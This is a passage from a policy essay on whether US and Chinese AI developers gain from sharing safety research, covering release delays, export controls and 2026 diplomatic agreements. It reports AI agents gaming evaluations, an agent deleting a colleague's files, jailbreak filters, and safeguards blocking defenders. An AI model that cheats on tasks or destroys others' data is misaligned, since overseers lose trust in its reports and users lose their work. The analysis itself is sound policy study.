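The best evidence that a safety constraint limits a company is that the company cites a safety reason for holding back a system it has or could soon have.

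In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

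The pause on releases is very close to a binding constraint in the race models. A better misuse filter would let Anthropic sell models it is currently holding back, so a shared finding about filters would give a leading company speed as well as safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Better ways of telling defenders from attackers would presumably widen the market for those models.

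It is less clear that the constraint slows the United States as a whole. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not pause with Anthropic, and a country's lead depends on its fastest company. The delay in training may not matter much even for Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

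The nearest Chinese example is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because, it said, the model had become better than planned at finding security holes. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured a similar 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is believable. After two weeks of testing with outside security partners, Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, but not under the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

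ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. But Z.ai sold access to the model from the first day, so the delay affected people who wanted to download it and did the company very little harm.

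Moonshot was less cautious. The British and American institutes reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, and Moonshot still published the weights after that. Moonshot may have judged the model too weak to do much damage, and the institutes' results partly support that judgment.

The lengths of these delays put a rough upper limit on what each side could gain. A perfect fix on launch day would have let Z.ai publish its weights two weeks earlier, which is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lag. A fix that prevented Anthropic's training delay would have saved at least six weeks, or about a fifth of the lag. The AI Futures Project estimates that the real effect on capability is much smaller, and comparing a delay in one company's training with a delay in another's release of weights can't establish which country safety holds back more. But the comparison does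 suggest that Chinese developers don't have a large stock of finished models that they could release only after a safety breakthrough.

Computing power probably holds Chinese developers back more than safety does. American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Bloomberg Intelligence says Chinese developers are building leaner models and perhaps giving up some performance as a result. A company in that position is near the limit of how capable it can make its models, and a safety technique won't get it more chips.

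### Content rules are a different constraint

Chinese developers face a strict requirement before they release a product, but it mostly concerns content that the state forbids. China's interim rules on generative AI services (2023) require companies to keep public chatbots from producing such content, including political content, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. A model can satisfy those rules and still help with a software attack. GLM-5.2 answers biological questions, which also shows that one kind of control need not imply the other.

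A delay caused by political content is not evidence of whether the company would wait for protection against catastrophe. Research on pathogens would not shorten such a delay, but research on refusals in general might, because a method that makes a model reliably decline one topic usually works for others. An American laboratory that publishes such a method could help a Chinese company comply with censorship rules sooner. Neither the race models nor the safety tests include this benefit to the laggard.

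Safety rules may yet hold back Chinese developers. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that policy analysts were warning that China could soon tighten its rules on downloadable weights as its models approach the frontier. Developers that now publish nearly everything would then have to show that a model was safe enough before releasing its weights.

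### What Chinese developers adopt

Chinese developers read and use published safety methods. ChinaTechNews reports that, for GLM-5.3, Z.ai described software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. American companies use the same combination. Shanghai AI Laboratory goes further in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests models for self-replication and uncontrolled AI research and proposes its own methods for reducing the risks. So some Chinese research is worth sharing with the United States.

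A lab can describe a safeguard and still struggle to make it work. Z.ai studied how GLM-5.3 exploited loopholes in its training tasks and tried to prevent this. It built automatic graders and used a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Yet a Z.ai model was among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests. We don't know how often the model would have cheated without these measures, so we can't say whether they had no effect or reduced cheating too little.

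Some evidence suggests that better methods would help. The Decoder reports that every frontier model UK AISI tested tried to cheat in hacking evaluations. UK AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour, so capability alone doesn't determine it. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so UK AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

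GLM-5.2's results are what one would expect if companies adopted mainly the safety methods that improve their products. The model resists hijacking well, and a business that lets an agent read its email will pay for that protection. It is much weaker at refusing biological questions, and hardly any customer would pay for a refusal. One model is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for the leader, because the safety findings it most wants its rival to use would be the ones with the least commercial appeal.

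### What safety methods cost

Training an agent not to cheat probably improves it. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space, as one did in Gray Swan's tests, hasn't done its job. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate and some of the strongest performance of any public model, so there is no sign that honesty on tasks requires a weaker system. A laggard that learned OpenAI's method would get a safer and more competitive agent.

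Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their filters against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic has since reported a version that needs much less computing power. Using nearly a quarter more computing power for every answer is a considerable sacrifice for a company short of chips. Export controls may therefore make Chinese developers less willing to adopt filters, and research that reduces the computing power filters need could do more for safety in China than research that makes them slightly stronger.

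But a filter is separate from the weights, and whoever downloads a model can leave the filter out. A company that publishes its weights needs protection that survives the download and withstands retraining. Perhaps it can get this by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. American companies that keep their weights private have less need of such methods, so the leader's research doesn't necessarily meet the laggard's most urgent need.

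### Do reckless developers ignore safety research?

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* suggests that reckless developers reject safety research for financial reasons. If so, sharing it would mainly help cautious developers, who might then use it to move faster while the most dangerous systems got no safer.

xAI offers a partial test. It is in the same country as OpenAI and Anthropic and can read everything they publish, yet Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs. Access to published research is plainly not enough. But xAI may have tried and failed, or lacked an unpublished technique that its competitors used, and cheating on tasks is hardly something that a profit-seeking company would want to keep.

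Google's results fit the argument less well. One of its models had the worst rate in the comparison, but another did fairly well, at 8.0%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A developer with a high rate now may therefore improve later.

In China, Z.ai and Moonshot reacted differently to similar warnings. GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks in CAISI's tests in July, and in August Z.ai added protections and briefly held back its next model's weights. Moonshot published its weights after an equally unfavourable assessment. Z.ai had a more dangerous model, so the companies' different reactions may not reflect only a difference in attitude.

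The argument that sharing safety research helps mainly cautious developers looks about half right. Even developers who were careless before adopt safety research when it improves their product or when their own tests alarm them. But they have much less reason to adopt methods that protect only third parties, so sharing those methods may help mainly the cautious unless some rule or bargain makes companies use them.

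### The five cases applied to today's powers

The one-shot illustration compared five situations, ranging from one where safety problems hold back the laggard to one where they hold back the leader. No single situation describes the United States and China, because each country has companies that behave differently.

| Case | Evidence for it today | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Held-back laggard | Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | Z.ai sold access meanwhile, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights |
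| (b) Reckless laggard | Chinese models with weak safeguards are available to download | Z.ai has added protections, and chips limit capability |
| (c) Distant laggard | Almost none | The lag is only four to eight months |
| (d) Laggard already has the knowledge | Published methods are open to all, and GLM-5.2 resists hijacking | Its refusals in biology are weaker than those of American models |
| (e) Leader held back | Anthropic paused releases until its filters improve | Other American companies did not pause |

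Case (c) is the easiest to rule out. For protection against catastrophic misuse, a mixture of (b) and (e) fits best. Most Chinese developers seem to release about the best systems they can build, while at least one leading American company has stronger models that it would release if its filters were better. "Reckless" is too strong a word for the Chinese developers, because their models have so far been less capable of serious harm. For agent hijacking, (d) is closer, and a new finding would help both sides sell agents.

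The evidence for (e) is direct but comes mainly from one company over a few weeks. The evidence against (a) is largely the absence of long delays, but companies may hold models back without announcing it. Case (a) could soon become accurate if Chinese models gained more dangerous abilities or Beijing restricted the release of weights. A clear sign would be a Chinese developer keeping a finished model from its paying customers, which Z.ai did not do with GLM-5.3.

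## What governments, companies and scientists on each side say and do

Officials in Washington and Beijing may know better than outsiders what shared safety research would do for each country, and if so, their behaviour is evidence of who expects to gain. But most public statements about AI also serve other purposes. A president who promises to stay ahead is partly addressing voters, and a government that calls for openness may want allies or chips. Statements are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's interest, and actions are usually stronger evidence than statements because acting requires giving something up.

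### American fears and hopes

In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). In the terms of the race models, this is a belief that losing would be very bad. But Trump was responding to calls to regulate AI and slow it down, and a country can share safety research without doing either, so his remark doesn't show how much of its lead he thinks the United States would lose by sharing.

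Some former officials favour talks with China. The best-reported argument is that talks help protect the United States, and it has little to do with making China safer. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an event in July, Chu called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going and what its failures and vulnerabilities are.

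American nuclear scientists gained information about China in much the same way. Knowing what a rival has already deployed would help an AI leader decide what to share. But Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read his remarks. If they expect the Americans to look for weaknesses, they have good reason to keep quiet about safety failures.

People outside government argue more clearly that a safer China helps the United States. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write that Washington can have a security interest in cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. They point to cyber incidents involving AI, which could spread through third countries and software that both powers use. Their argument is good because it rests on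 shared harm and doesn't depend on goodwill. They say China has the same interest, but they don't ask whether one side would gain more.

The heads of two leading American companies want more international cooperation than Trump does. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council in September. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways for governments to check each other's promises, and finally setting up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Neither proposal would require giving a rival a safety technique. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification, so both men have a commercial interest in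 such rules.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the council an example of help going the other way. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July, its staff tried to use closed American models to defend it, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Delangue's business depends on open models, which gives him a motive for telling the story, but it shows that a laggard's technology can help protect a company from the leader's.

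### How Chinese writers see the lag and the danger

Chinese writers differ over how far behind China is. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, an article in a Communist Party magazine, Yang (2026) says that China has long been a follower in AI and often has to catch up when the technology changes. Yang lists the main bottlenecks as advanced training chips, an incomplete domestic system of hardware and software, foreign control of the leading programming frameworks, and a shortage of basic researchers, but does not list safety. This fits the evidence that a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back more than safety does, although articles of this kind often stress weaknesses to argue for self-reliance.

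Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, is more confident than Yang, arguing that the gap keeps narrowing and contrasting cheap Chinese models, whose weights can be downloaded, with the closed models of leading American companies. Their difference matters for any bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that thinks it is close to the leader would rather race than accept a deal that preserves the gap. A laggard will want chips more than safety research if it thinks chips are its main problem.

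Qing Yuan (2026) makes the most direct Chinese request for shared safety research in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Qing wants countries to speed up the development and open-source sharing of tools that identify risks, trace software vulnerabilities and detect deepfakes. Qing writes that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that incompatible disclosure rules delayed the response. Qing also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

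jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing does not call for a slowdown. The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, they see both a smaller prize and a smaller danger than their American competitors do, and would probably value research on catastrophic risks less.

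Besides requesting safety tools, Qing's essay calls for computing power, training and simple applications for developing countries. Qing blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for a loss of trust that has stalled open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Because full agreement is out of reach for now, Qing suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects may be a sensible way to build trust, but they would do very little about the danger to human survival.

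Qing opposes countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which comes close to accusing the United States of using safety as a pretext for preserving its lead. Pakistan's representative at the Security Council expressed the suspicion more explicitly, warning against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes the warning as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies.

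This suspicion is reasonable when the safety measure is a ban on chips, which slows China down whether or not it prevents an accident. It makes little sense for published safety research, which Chinese developers are free to use. Warnings fall in between, because a lagging power has reason to distrust one it can't check.

None of this shows how much Beijing expects to gain from safety research, because a lagging power would ask for open access whether it wanted safer systems, faster development or the support of developing countries.

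### Which research is least risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of sharing. Two are from the leader's test (advancing capabilities everywhere and helping the rival catch up), and the others are leaks of sensitive information and sabotage by a partner. The paper compares four areas of research.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Leaks secrets | Allows sabotage |
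|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or computing power) | Unlikely for most methods | Unlikely if both sides already know what they are checking | Inspectors could learn about chips and security | A partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols (written standards and good practice) | Unlikely, since they set down existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may shape standards to suit themselves |
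| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | Possible, since the same tools serve capability research | Possible, but sharing makes a rival's progress easier to see | Depends on what national systems it uses | A partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | Only indirectly, if developers aim for high scores | Yes, if the tests include ways to get the best out of a model | Likely in tests of hacking | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

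Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals to work on together, but they don't rule out the other two areas they consider. They use the instruction "think step by step" to show how sharing evaluation methods could help a rival. The instruction helps testers see the most a model can do, but it also makes the model perform better, and developers have since built it into some products. A leader that shared its latest methods for finding dangerous abilities might likewise show its rival how to bring those abilities out.

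The paper notes that a leading state, or one that believes it is leading, may refuse to cooperate for fear of losing ground, but its assessment of each area does not depend on which state is ahead. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation to later research, so it covers only one side of a leader's decision about whether to share.

This is a serious gap, because the research that is safest to share may also do the least good. A protocol that records what both sides know resembles sharing research with a laggard that already has it, which changes neither the laggard's distance behind the leader nor the danger. It helps only if it leads more developers to act on what they know. Verification is more promising, although it doesn't make any system safer by itself. In Gan's simulation, halving the cost of monitoring prolonged a pause by more than matched safety research did.

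The four areas also leave out most of the research whose relative gains are hardest to judge, such as training methods that stop agents from cheating and filters that block misuse. A government that followed the ranking would avoid the hard decisions but forgo some of the largest possible benefits.

### The Singapore Consensus and the aircraft analogy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more optimistic. In it, Bengio and colleagues claim that sharing does little competitive harm, because misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere, and a few notorious incidents could turn the public against the technology everywhere. They compare such sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

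The comparison with aviation works when an accident frightens passengers away from flying altogether, but less well when safety problems stop only one company from selling its product. After two crashes, regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, and Airbus delivered far more aircraft than Boeing that year. A fix from Airbus would have made flying safer, but it would also have put its competitor's best-selling aircraft back on the market. A lagging AI power that can't release its systems because of safety problems is in Boeing's position, and the Consensus doesn't discuss that case.

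The Consensus also doesn't address which country is ahead. It estimates that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, but doesn't use this lag to work out who would gain from sharing. That subject would have been awkward for its contributors, who include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is still significant that people from competing companies agreed on the general claim, though they contributed as experts and didn't commit their employers to sharing anything.

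The two documents are not independent evidence, because the Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of its claim, and Bucknall, Bengio and at least two others worked on both. The Consensus also goes further than its source. It counts some risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, whereas Bucknall and colleagues found evaluations harder to share than verification or protocols. Agreement is stronger on standards. In *Governing AI before it governs us*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Jia and Wang (2026) also propose beginning with technical safety standards, which they call "the lowest common denominator among states".

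### What the governments agreed in 2026

The reported results of the 2026 talks between the United States and China include no exchange of safety research. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold new government talks on AI safety. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but Bucknall and colleagues record an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024.

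Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington. Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work together against the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned another dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

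An incident report does little to make the receiving country's AI systems more capable, but it can prevent shared harm. However, Zhang and Du point out that whoever discloses a failure bears the burden of doing so and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Suppose each country has one incident to report, reporting it harms that country by 3 units, and each report saves both countries 2 units of damage. A country that reports alone loses 1 unit, but if both report, each gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where Snidal found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most.

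An incident channel may also benefit one side more than the other. If the leader runs more agents and reports two incidents while the laggard reports one, the three reports might save each country 6 units of resources. The leader uses 6 units to make its reports and has no net gain, while the laggard uses 3 and has a net gain of 3. If most incidents come from the laggard's systems, the leader gains more. The United States proposed the channel, which suggests that it was worried about incidents in China, or at least did not expect to do most of the reporting. But Bessent may simply have wanted an agreement to announce at the summit.

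Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Such a rule can reduce danger without giving either side any knowledge, so it avoids the problem of unequal gains. But its value depends on each side's confidence that the other will follow it, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work.

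### Restrictions and ordinary openness

Washington further tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Looser controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. China has also used export restrictions, limiting sales of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Both governments were using their control of materials and components as leverage while they discussed AI safety.

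Scientists have been more open. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and remained so through 2022, the last year in the data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, but Chinese developers can read any that are published openly. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

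### Do the leader and the laggard act as the models predict?

In its chip policy, the United States behaves like a leader worried about relative gains. More computing power would let Chinese developers build more capable systems, so sharing it would narrow the US lead without necessarily improving safety.

American behaviour on safety research is much more generous. Companies and universities publish many of their methods, and CAISI publishes the weaknesses it finds in Chinese models. In the one-shot models, the case for sharing is strongest for warnings like these. But this openness is weak evidence that the government expects to gain from sharing. Researchers publish to build their reputations and attract colleagues, and CAISI's reports may also discourage customers from choosing Chinese models.

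China behaves like the laggard in the race models when it asks for open access and fewer controls. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best AI models, which fits the race models less well, since a laggard that cared only about winning would keep its advances secret. The companies have commercial reasons to publish, because free or cheap AI models attract customers who might otherwise buy American ones. The race models assume a single prize and leave out such motives.

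The models also make a more specific prediction that nobody has tested. A leader should share safety techniques freely with a laggard that is already at its capability ceiling, but be much more careful with one that is waiting for a safety fix. None of the American officials quoted here draws this distinction.

Chinese companies' response to a specific American offer would be better evidence than anything the two governments have said so far. Washington could offer a method for keeping safeguards in place when users download and retrain a model, which Chinese developers need more than most of their American competitors do. If Chinese companies adopted it and kept releasing models at the same pace, that would suggest safety had not been holding them back. If they quickly released stronger models that they had kept from customers, the American fear of helping a rival catch up would look much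 better supported.
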